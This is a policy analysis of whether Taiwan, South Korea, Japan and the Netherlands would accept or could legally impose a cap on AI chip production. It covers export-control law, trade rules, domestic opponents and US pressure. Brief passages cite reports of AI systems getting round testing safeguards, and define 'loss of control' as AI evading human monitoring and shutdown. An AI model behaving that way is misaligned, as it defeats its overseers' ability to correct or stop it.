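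Cho also spoke about AI's dangers in June, at the first meeting of a national committee on AI strategy. He said governments had to take seriously problems such as deepfake fraud, disinformation and even whether AI is conscious. He wanted Taiwan to become an example of good AI use, based on freedom and democracy, as well as a manufacturing power. But NOWnews' *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* reports that he also called for Taiwan to keep its lead in hardware and described plans to spend more than NT$130 billion (roughly $4 billion) over four years on computing infrastructure, home-grown AI, applications and training. He did not present the two aims as conflicting, and so far the government has not had to choose between them.

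### South Korea

South Korea's science minister and deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was more direct, writing on 16 September that "we cannot afford to slow down the pace of AI development", according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He argued that a country in the lead can adjust its pace, but one trying to catch up while creating new markets cannot. He warned that countries without frontier models could fall behind in industry, national security and economic growth. He also said that work on safety should keep pace with the technology.

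Bae was talking about AI models and did not mention memory chips. Bloomberg's coverage linked his stance to South Korea's gains from the chip boom, and Shorouk News' *نائب رئيس وزراء كوريا الجنوبية* relays that coverage in Arabic.

His argument could still be used against a cap, because American companies would keep the large stock of chips they already own while South Korean companies would have to build theirs from a limited supply. Reserving some chips for countries trying to catch up might meet this objection, but it would not replace the export income South Korea would lose. Bae did not mention that loss, though his colleagues in the finance ministry presumably would.

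South Korea's government wants to catch up in AI and make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its science ministry is planning a new frontier AI project to strengthen national security and strategic industries, according to the journalist Lee's *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung said in July that AI gave South Korea a chance to turn from a follower into a global leader, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). On 2 November he again promised bold investment, this time to raise the economy's growth potential, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee vows bold investment in AI, future growth engines* (2026). The summer's hacking incidents do not seem to have changed his plans.

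Yet South Korea has a longer record on AI safety than these speeches suggest. It co-hosted an international AI summit with Britain in Seoul in May 2024, and it has a state-backed AI safety institute and an AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. At the Seoul summit, a group of companies that included Samsung promised not to develop or deploy an AI model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. This promise to stop in some circumstances is stronger than most summit language. But it covers only the models Samsung builds for itself, so Samsung could keep it while selling memory to any AI company.

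### Japan

Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security by video on 9 November and named "loss of control" as a new security challenge, alongside the use of AI in cyberattacks. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) explains the term as AI evading human monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, making it extremely difficult for people to regain control. Takaichi said the effects would cross borders and that countries had to work together.

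Japan then declined to sign the meeting's declaration, although it was not binding. The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said that Japan should not commit itself in advance to any particular approach at this stage, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. However, the text published by the Dutch government, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists Japan as a signatory. Kihara's statement is better evidence because he was speaking for the Japanese government.

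Japan may have stayed out because it wants to lead its own efforts. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for governing advanced AI, while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that Japan would encourage other countries to make better use of the framework, and that she wanted to host an AI summit soon. Japan could therefore want to avoid a French text without being any less worried about AI. It may also want to avoid regulation that could slow Japanese companies. Takaichi stressed that there were several ways to oversee AI and that countries had to combine safety with innovation.

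Japan's domestic AI policy puts growth first. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages research and use. In July, Takaichi announced a review of the law so that the government could evaluate powerful models itself, and said she would strengthen Japan's AI safety institute, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), a record from the prime minister's office. In October, Kihara gave ministers until the end of the year to plan how to spread AI through the economy faster, but left "strengthening AI governance" until after the New Year, according to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026).

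Takaichi calls AI an "accelerator" of growth, and her government's growth plan concentrates investment in 17 strategic fields, including AI and semiconductors, for five years from the 2027 financial year. Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ普及「年内に行動計画」* reports that projects with special importance for economic security would have a separate budget. To qualify, a project would have to help make Japan more self-reliant, give it an advantage over other countries or make it indispensable to them. A cap would also rely on Japan being indispensable, but the government is paying for that indispensability in the hope of more production.

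For the sake of its AI users, though not its toolmakers, Japan might prefer MIRI's proposed treaty, which would ban large training runs, to a cap on chip output. Its digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, told Jiji Press in *Digital Minister to Promote Narrow AI Development* that he wants Japan to compete with the United States and China through AI that controls robots and narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific fields. A ban on large training runs might leave much of this work unaffected. A cap on accelerators would be less selective, because a hospital's diagnostic system and a future superintelligence may need the same chips.

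### The Netherlands

The Netherlands has supported both of the main international statements on AI safety that followed the summer's incidents. Finland and Norway launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September, around the UN General Assembly's annual meeting. The text (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed it by the next day. Neither South Korea nor Japan is on the list of supporters in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Taiwan is also absent, but it is not a UN member and may not have been invited.

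The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also urges UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution could one day help to verify a cap. But the call does not propose a slowdown, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no binding rules and does not specify the thresholds. The Dutch government has therefore agreed to explore creating the institution, but has not agreed to any limit for it to enforce.

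The Paris declaration of 9 November goes into more detail, mostly about AI developers. Those that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, committed to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down their models, even during training. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The declaration does not mention chips, and neither ASML nor any chip manufacturer signed it. The governments also declared an interest in making advanced AI "widely available to all", which would be harder with fewer accelerators.

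The Netherlands is also bound by a law with more force, the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training at a tenth of this level, so the EU supervises models that the treaty would prohibit. The Act's duties fall on AI companies, few of which are Dutch, so supporting it has been much easier for Dutch ministers than telling ASML to sell fewer machines would be.

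### What business leaders say

Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, said in October that superintelligence could become "super dangerous" in the wrong hands. Son could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, because SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm and has put nearly $65 billion into OpenAI. According to NDTV's *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'*, he wanted countries to build trust so that they could control powerful AI and benefit from it together. He also predicted that AI would account for at least a fifth of the world economy by 2040. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is less worried and has dismissed fears about AI as overblown.

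T.H. Tung, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron, compared the AI race to three sports cars speeding through city streets. He too wanted better control of the risks, but he opposed halting innovation (Liao, 2026, *AI safety debate heats up*). Son and Tung show that business leaders in chip-producing countries can take the danger seriously, but their comments give little sign that the industry would accept making fewer chips.

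### How much is a signature worth?

Whether a declaration tells us anything about a government's willingness to accept a cap depends on how many unwilling governments would sign it too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government has a 10 percent chance of being willing. If 90 percent of willing governments would sign, but so would 70 percent of unwilling ones, the chance after it signs is

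(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5 percent.

The signature has barely changed the estimate. A refusal would change it more, lowering it to about 3.6 percent, because few willing governments would turn down something so easy to sign. By this reasoning, Dutch support for the two statements is weak evidence for consent, and Japan's decision in Paris is somewhat stronger evidence against it.

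The United Arab Emirates endorsed the September call while planning some of the world's largest AI data centres, so a government can support safety rules without wanting fewer chips. Britain and France were missing from the September list but signed in Paris seven weeks later. South Korea's absence from both may therefore reflect diplomacy or timing more than its final position. In October, South Korea and Japan joined an American-led effort by 17 countries to speed up scientific research with AI, which fits both their growth plans and their ties with Washington.

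The four governments' positions roughly follow their economic interests. South Korea and Taiwan, which earn the most from AI chips per person, responded to calls for a slowdown by talking about competitiveness and demand. Japan and the Netherlands, which earn less, have said more about losing control of AI. This suggests that governments may voice less concern about AI when acting on it would cost them more, but the pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only four cases and the Netherlands often acts with its European neighbours.

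None of the four governments appears to have accepted a substantial economic loss for the sake of AI safety. They have paid for safety institutes, and their AI laws impose some costs on developers, but these are small next to the income from chips. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China at a real cost to the company, but it did so on national security grounds. A minister could defend those restrictions by pointing to a foreign military that might use the machines, but defending a cap would also require persuading voters that chips sold to friendly countries were dangerous.

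## Could the four governments legally limit production, and who at home would resist?

All four governments can stop a company from exporting certain chips or chipmaking machines without a licence, but none appears to have a standing power to limit how many accelerators a chipmaker produces. Because these companies sell nearly everything to foreign customers, however, a limit on exports could work as a limit on production.

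### When an export quota works as a cap

A factory can export its chips, sell them at home or store them. Leaving storage aside, the output it can sustain is

Q = X + D,

where X is the export quota and D is what home buyers take. Suppose Taiwan makes nine million accelerators a year and Taiwanese buyers take 300,000 of them. An export quota of six million would then hold output to 6.3 million without any law on production. The Dutch government would have an even tighter hold on ASML, since no Dutch fab uses EUV machines. But ASML can generally ship to other EU countries without an export licence, so Intel's factory in Ireland could keep buying.

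The weak point is that home demand can grow. An American cloud company that could not get enough chips out of Taiwan could build a data centre there and sell the computing power over the internet. Taiwan's economy ministry already sees this problem in controls on China, because restricted buyers can rent computing power abroad, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？* (2026). Taiwan's tight electricity supply would limit such building. South Korea wants more data centres, but a quota on its memory exports would still work well because most HBM has to go abroad for packaging.

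An export quota under Taiwanese law also would not cover factories in other countries. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects the island to have 70 to 80 percent of high-end chip capacity in 2035, with the rest abroad, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／川普要掌握台50%晶片產能 龔明鑫回應* (2026).

Companies may even move production to escape a control. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 survey of export control laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the case, citing a World Bank analysis. A photoresist maker could respond to a quota the same way, but TSMC would find it much harder because a leading-edge fab takes years to build.

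Another problem is that buyers would have good reason to stockpile if governments announced a cap on accelerators months before it began. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking machines in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively, and Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. CSIS reports from Chinese customs data that China imported $5 billion of such equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

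### Taiwan already has a law for export quotas

Taiwan's law comes close to what a cap would need. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) makes free trade the default but permits restrictions under international agreements, or for reasons that include public security and simply "policy". Article 16 lets the trade authorities set export quotas to carry out an agreement, and give them away, charge for them or auction them. An auction would give the state some of the extra money that buyers pay when chips are scarce. The ministry's *Enforcement Rules of the Foreign Trade Act* (2005) also let officials ask a bank or trade association to run the quotas, as Taiwan did for years with textiles.

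The system's penalties would be poorly suited to chips. A company that forges quota documents or evades inspection faces a fine of at most NT$300,000 (about $9,000), less than a third of the price of one H100. The authorities can also take back its quota or suspend its exports for three to six months. TSMC would fear a suspension far more than the fine, but the government would fear it too, because a suspension would stop much of the country's trade.

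The government would also need the legislature's approval. If it bans trade with a particular country on security grounds, or suspends exports to carry out an international agreement, it has a month to submit the measure to the legislature for ratification. An agreement that requires a new law takes effect only once the legislature passes that law.

A change planned in 2026 would bring AI chips under this system. China is already on Taiwan's list of restricted destinations, but only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, according to 公視新聞網's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026). The restrictions on China don't cover chips or key wafer materials. 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴* (2026) reports that Liu Wei-lien, the head of the trade agency, told legislators the original purpose was to protect Taiwan's competitive advantage.

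As a result, someone who sends Nvidia servers to China without permission may break American rules without committing a Taiwanese export crime. When Taiwan made its first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026).

Kung said on 12 October that the government would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to the controlled list, which would make unauthorised shipments to China a crime. He gave no start date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The plan follows promises Taiwan made in a trade agreement with the United States. Under the existing act, the maximum penalty would be five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million. Legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) want to write the chip controls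 into the act itself. Their bill would set penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, including for goods sent through a third country. The ministry has not opposed the bill, according to 聯合新聞網's *對陸半導體出口 經濟部：研議擴大管制* (2026).

The bill may be unnecessary. Ching-Fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a legislative hearing on 2 November that the ministry could publish a longer list under its existing powers. He doubted that the present fines would deter anyone, since one buyer in a recent smuggling case had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, as 聯合新聞網's *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* (2026) reports.

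Although the plan is about China, it could make a cap easier. Exporters need permission to send a listed good anywhere, with criminal penalties for restricted destinations and administrative ones elsewhere. Officials would therefore have a licensing system covering every accelerator that left Taiwan, including those bound for the United States. But they would have to start refusing licences to trusted customers when the year's quota ran out, which would be new. At present they do not handle the American licences for these chips. The ministry said on 17 November that the US customers who place the orders apply for them, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

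Taiwan's brief restriction on chip exports to South Africa suggests that it would be cautious. It imposed the restriction in 2025 during a dispute over the location of its unofficial embassy there and reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to turn semiconductors into a weapon.

Taiwan's government has more experience deciding where TSMC builds. Its "N-2" rule lets TSMC use abroad only processes at least two generations behind its best at home, a science official told legislators, according to Taiwan News. When Taiwan revised its industrial innovation law in 2025, the government had spoken of a one-generation gap, according to heise online's *Now official*. The revised law requires ministry approval for large investments abroad and lets officials attach conditions, but the official text (Ministry of Economic Affairs,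 2025) lets the cabinet decide when that article takes effect.

These rules do not limit production, but a cap might fail without them, because TSMC could respond to a Taiwanese quota by expanding abroad. The rules would not undo approvals already given. On 31 March 2026 the ministry allowed TSMC to use its three-nanometre process at its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which will be able to process 15,000 wafers a month from 2028 (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*).

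### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allows the trade minister to restrict exports to fulfil a treaty, and to set limits by quantity, value or destination. If South Korea joined a chip treaty, the government could therefore probably cap HBM exports by official notice. A separate industrial technology law requires companies to get approval, or in some cases to notify the government, before they transfer a "national core technology" abroad. According to CSIS, South Korea has used this law many times to stop transfers to China that would harm its companies' competitiveness, even without a direct military concern. The government could use the same law to stop SK Hynix from moving a capped production line to another country, although the law's purpose is to keep the industry strong.

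Japan's main tool is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it used in 2023 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The act also lets the government require approval for exports in order to carry out international agreements. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court found that the government had acted unlawfully when it refused to let exhibitors send goods to China because of a Cold War embargo, since the act then permitted such limits only for economic reasons. Parliament later added international peace and security to the act's purposes, but an official who refused a licence because of AI risk would still need to connect the refusal to one of those purposes.

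The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 would help much less. It lets the Japanese government subsidise supplies of semiconductors and other critical goods, screen equipment used in essential infrastructure, fund important research and keep sensitive patents secret. It contains no general power to make a chip company produce less. Japan's chip subsidies have instead required recipients to promise to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when supplies are short, so the government might have to rewrite its own contracts before it could impose a cut.

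### The Dutch need the EU

Only the European Union can make trade policy for its members, so the Netherlands cannot sign its own treaty setting quotas for ASML's exports unless the EU authorises it. But the Netherlands can control exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that are not on the EU's list when public security or human rights require it. Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation gives it this power, which it used for its 2023 rule on chipmaking machines.

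"Public security" is a fairly broad term. In a 1995 case about a German furnace bound for Libya, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the term could include a serious disturbance to foreign relations. Dutch ministers could argue that uncontrolled AI is a security threat too. But they would be refusing machines to friendly countries whose governments might deny the danger, and ASML would probably challenge the refusal in court.

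The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 allows ministers to give companies orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The government first used it in 2025, in its dispute with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. Because the act is meant to keep goods available, a minister could hardly use it to cut production, so a direct limit on ASML's output would almost certainly need a new law.

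### What has changed since the CSIS survey?

CSIS found that the allies generally had enough power to control advanced chips and machines, and that political will and enforcement explained much of the difference between their policies and America's. Their powers were still narrower than those of the United States, since most could restrict an unlisted product only if someone might use it for weapons or certain military purposes. CSIS also found that the United States had placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies, but no ally had publicly done so.

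Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in June 2025. That November, the EU added more chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to its common control list, although international export control groups had not agreed on these additions. Both changes make it easier to control who gets chips, but they did not create a power to limit total world output.

### Property, cartels and trade rules

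A new law limiting production would have to respect property rights. South Korea's constitution requires compensation when the state takes or restricts property for public need. Another article lets the state control the management of private companies only under a law that meets urgent needs of national defence or the economy. A production quota is milder than a takeover, but Samsung's lawyers could argue that deciding how much a company produces is a central part of managing it. Japan's constitution also requires just compensation for property taken for public use, and Taiwan's permits limits on property rights only by law and where necessary.

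Compensation would depend on how suddenly a government acted. In 2022 a court in The Hague rejected compensation claims by the energy companies RWE and Uniper over a Dutch law that bans coal-fired electricity from 2030. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property but found it proportionate, partly because the owners had years to adjust. A chip cap that began within months would give ASML a stronger claim. If a production cut reduced SK Hynix's operating profit by a tenth from its level in the third quarter of 2026, full compensation would be more than 8 trillion won ($6 billion) a quarter.

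The companies could not safely avoid these problems by agreeing on a limit among themselves. Competition law in all four places generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and American law can apply to foreign cartels whose products enter the United States. In 2005, Samsung and the company that is now SK Hynix agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million, respectively, for fixing the prices of DRAM memory chips.

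An informal request from a ministry would give companies little protection under competition law. In 1980 the Tokyo High Court held that Japanese oil refiners had broken competition law by limiting output together, even though they had worked closely with the trade ministry. It acquitted them because the ministry's involvement had led them to believe they were acting lawfully. A binding government order would be safer. In 2021 an American appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to coordinate.

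Domestic law makes export quotas the easiest measure to adopt, but Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids them. That is why China lost a dispute over its rare-earth quotas at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2014 and Japan lost an earlier case over chips in 1988. A limit on production itself, applied equally to chips for home and foreign buyers, would be easier to defend, because Article XI covers restrictions on trade, not production. Governments could also tax exports, since Article XI exempts taxes, but some newer trade agreements forbid export taxes.

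A government could also invoke GATT's security exception, Article XXI. It covers actions that a state considers necessary to protect its "essential security interests", but only in certain cases, such as trade in military supplies or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. A war or a serious crisis between states would qualify more easily than a forecast about superintelligence. Article XXI also protects actions taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would give a cap stronger legal protection, but either the United States or China could veto it.

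Trade law would probably do more to delay a cap than to prevent it. A government would have to bring a case, and the largest buyers' governments might be parties to the agreement. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since late 2019, so a losing state can block a final ruling by appealing. An angry importing country would be more likely to retaliate with tariffs than to wait for a judgment.

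### Who could block it?

A cap by treaty would need approval from politicians who represent the people with most to lose.

| | Formal approval for a treaty cap | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Cabinet and Legislative Yuan | TSMC, its shareholders and probably both main parties |
| South Korea | President, and National Assembly if the treaty is costly or needs a law | Samsung, SK Hynix, shareholders and chipmaking regions |
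| Japan | Cabinet and Diet | Toolmakers, materials firms and the industry ministry |
| Netherlands | EU institutions for trade terms; Dutch parliament for national commitments | ASML, its suppliers and the Eindhoven region |

In Taiwan, the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and its smaller ally, the Taiwan People's Party, together hold a majority in the legislature. The KMT wants more control over TSMC, and in February 2026 it announced plans for a chip security bill that would limit the share of chip capacity that companies build overseas and require the legislature's consent before they export core technology, according to 聯合新聞網's *防科技業、護國神山外移* (2026). Such a law could help Taiwan keep production at home under a cap. But the KMT wants to keep the industry in Taiwan, not shrink it, and the consent rule would give its legislators another veto.

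Kung opposed the bill. He warned that strict limits could drive companies to move research abroad and weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection from attack that its importance in chips is thought to provide, according to NOWnews' *藍營擬推《晶片國安法》* (2026). DPP legislator Lin Chu-yin also objected, asking since when TSMC, a private company, had to answer to the legislature, in 自由時報's *傅崐萁拋「晶片國安法」* (2026). Her party could face the same argument if its own government proposed a cap. The legislature could also resist a cap through its control of the budget, one of several powers over chip policy that Lawfare describes.

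Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC through its National Development Fund, which has a representative on the board. The stake and the board seat give the government information and influence but nowhere near control. More than a million Taiwanese also own shares directly, and with so many voters sharing its interests, TSMC does not need to campaign loudly. Three of its representatives attended the November hearing on export controls and did not speak, according to 聯合新聞網's *經部擴大管制晶片輸陸* (2026).

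In South Korea, the state-run National Pension Service is among the largest shareholders in both memory makers, and around five million people owned Samsung shares in 2025. The unions may be less predictable. A 2025 wage agreement at SK Hynix promised workers a tenth of operating profit as bonuses, so they could accept a quota that raised prices and profits. Construction workers and towns waiting for new fabs would lose under the same quota. Politicians in the southwest would have to explain what had happened to the chipmaking centre planned for their region. Cities that already have fabs depend on the companies' taxes, which fell when both chipmakers made large losses on chips in 2023.

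Japan's government owns part of the supply chain despite the country's free-market laws. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR for about ¥900 billion. Ministers could probably persuade JSR to cooperate more easily than they could persuade Shin-Etsu or Tokyo Electron, which have private shareholders. But the fund bought JSR to help it grow and to strengthen Japanese materials makers, and the industry ministry would have to abandon that plan to support a cap.

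The Dutch state owns no comparable stake in ASML, but the company has shown that it can influence the government. In early 2024, after ASML complained about limits on foreign workers and crowded infrastructure, Dutch newspapers reported that it might expand abroad. Ministers began an effort to keep that expansion in the Netherlands, called Operation Beethoven, and promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, education and the power grid around Eindhoven. ASML then made plans to grow there. A threat to expand abroad would be weaker against a worldwide freeze, because a new factory in another member state would face the same lack of orders. It would be strongest if the Netherlands acted alone, or if the United States stayed outside the agreement and offered ASML a site.

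## How has the United States obtained their cooperation on chips?

Since 2018 the United States has repeatedly asked its allies to sell less chip technology to China. The Netherlands and Japan have agreed to much of this, often within a year, but they still let their companies maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs. Washington has mostly wanted Taiwan to build more chip factories in the United States. It has never asked any of the four governments to make fewer chips in total, so their responses to past American pressure are only limited evidence of how they would respond to a cap.

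### The EUV machine that China never received

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials wanted to stop the sale but had no legal power to do so. US export controls cover a foreign product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For a machine like this one the threshold was then 25 percent, and ASML's machine fell below it.

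They turned to persuasion instead. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece defending Trump's freedom to bargain with allies, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019, about a year after the Dutch had granted it, and the machine was never shipped.

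The United States got all it asked for, and the Dutch government did not have to pass a law or announce a ban. The immediate cost was small because the EUV machine was worth about $150 million, or roughly 1 percent of ASML's sales that year, but ASML also lost any later EUV orders from China.

### What Japan and the Netherlands agreed to in 2023

In October 2022 the United States stopped its own toolmakers from equipping advanced Chinese fabs, and it asked Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan and the Netherlands were enforcing new licensing rules within eleven months of the American restrictions.

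The Dutch rules covered ASML's newest immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and are one step below EUV. They left out older immersion machines, and neither country banned maintenance. Chinese companies bought what they still could, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

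The United States then moved to restrict two of the older models. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold for American parts to zero for these machines when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, so a single American component was enough to require an American licence. It exempted countries that had their own export controls on the machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government accepted the restriction by adding both models to its own controls, which also let it decide on each sale again. ASML told shareholders that it would now apply to The Hague for the licences.

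### The dispute over servicing

In 2024 US officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to ban their companies from servicing machines that Chinese fabs already own, which would eventually reduce what those fabs could make. The United States already barred American companies from doing such work at advanced fabs. That summer, US officials threatened to use the foreign direct product rule if the allies did not tighten their controls.

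This rule applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. A chip from a Taiwanese fab can fall under it because the fab uses American tools. In 2020 Trump's first administration used the rule to cut off Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying it within four months. The United States did not need a Taiwanese law, because TSMC could not risk losing American machines and software.

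Washington did not carry out its threat against the Dutch and Japanese. When it extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted both countries, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The same package required an American licence for HBM sales to China, including sales by SK Hynix and Samsung. South Korea had less bargaining power, partly because its companies also need American permission to import tools for their plants in China.

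The Dutch government soon added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls, but it did not agree to restrict servicing. As of June 2026, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service advanced machines in Chinese fabs known to make leading-edge chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American companies such as Applied Materials could not. Members of Congress saw this as both unfair to American companies and a gap in the controls.

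### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced on 2 April 2026, would set a deadline for meeting these requests. It would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and tighten controls on five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

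Under the Senate version, US officials would first have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to negotiate comparable controls with the allies (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, names the foreign direct product rule as the means, but recommends seeking cooperation first and imposing unilateral controls only as a last resort.

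As of early December 2026, the act is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to put it into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The toolmakers have won some changes. An early amendment dropped a nationwide ban on one type of etching machine, and the latest text lets companies service restricted machines with American permission.

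The Dutch government has tried to stop the MATCH Act, not just soften it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told MPs on 26 November that the bill's restrictions go "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament has written to Congress urging it to rethink the bill (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls, not impose them on each other. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Mediafax, *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*). A French minister said the EU would respond if companies like ASML were harmed (tv3.lt, *ES ragina JAV neriboti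 ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*).

The Netherlands says it shares the American concern about uncontrolled exports, but Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that he would rather judge each licence application separately than refuse whole countries. ASML argues that a ban would push China to develop its own machines sooner. That objection would be much weaker against a cap that also bound China, since Chinese toolmakers would lose customers too.

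### Joining Pax Silica while fighting the bill

The Netherlands has been more willing to join American projects that require little of it. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration when the United States launched the group in December 2025. The Netherlands attended the launch but joined only in June 2026. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* (Martindale, 2026) describes the Dutch decision to join as important because of ASML.

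The declaration is not binding and does not limit what members sell to China or how many chips they make. Signing it did not settle the dispute over the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma was in Washington the same week to discuss the bill and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Xu (2026) reported in *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* that Dutch chip companies were meanwhile joining a trade delegation to China. Pax Silica could give the United States a forum in which to propose a cap, but Dutch membership is weak evidence of how the Netherlands would answer.

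### Taiwan's trade deal asks for more factories

Taiwan reached its deal with the United States in two parts, an investment memorandum on 15 January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. The terms below come from Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*, the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, and Manufacturing Dive.

| What Taiwan offers | What the United States offers |
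|---|---|
| Companies invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, including $100 billion that TSMC had already promised | Tariffs on most Taiwanese goods fall from 20% to 15% |
| The government guarantees up to $250 billion of credit for further investment | Companies building US chip plants can import chips worth 2.5 times the planned capacity without extra chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished |
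| Taiwan removes or reduces 99% of its tariff barriers | Imports above the quota pay a preferential rate |
| Taiwan plans to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029 | Taiwan gets treatment at least as good as any other country's if chip tariffs rise |

The chip tariffs rest on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to the United States. He said companies that did not build there would probably face a 100 percent tariff. He also said that the Taiwanese "need to keep our president happy" because Trump was the key to protecting their country.

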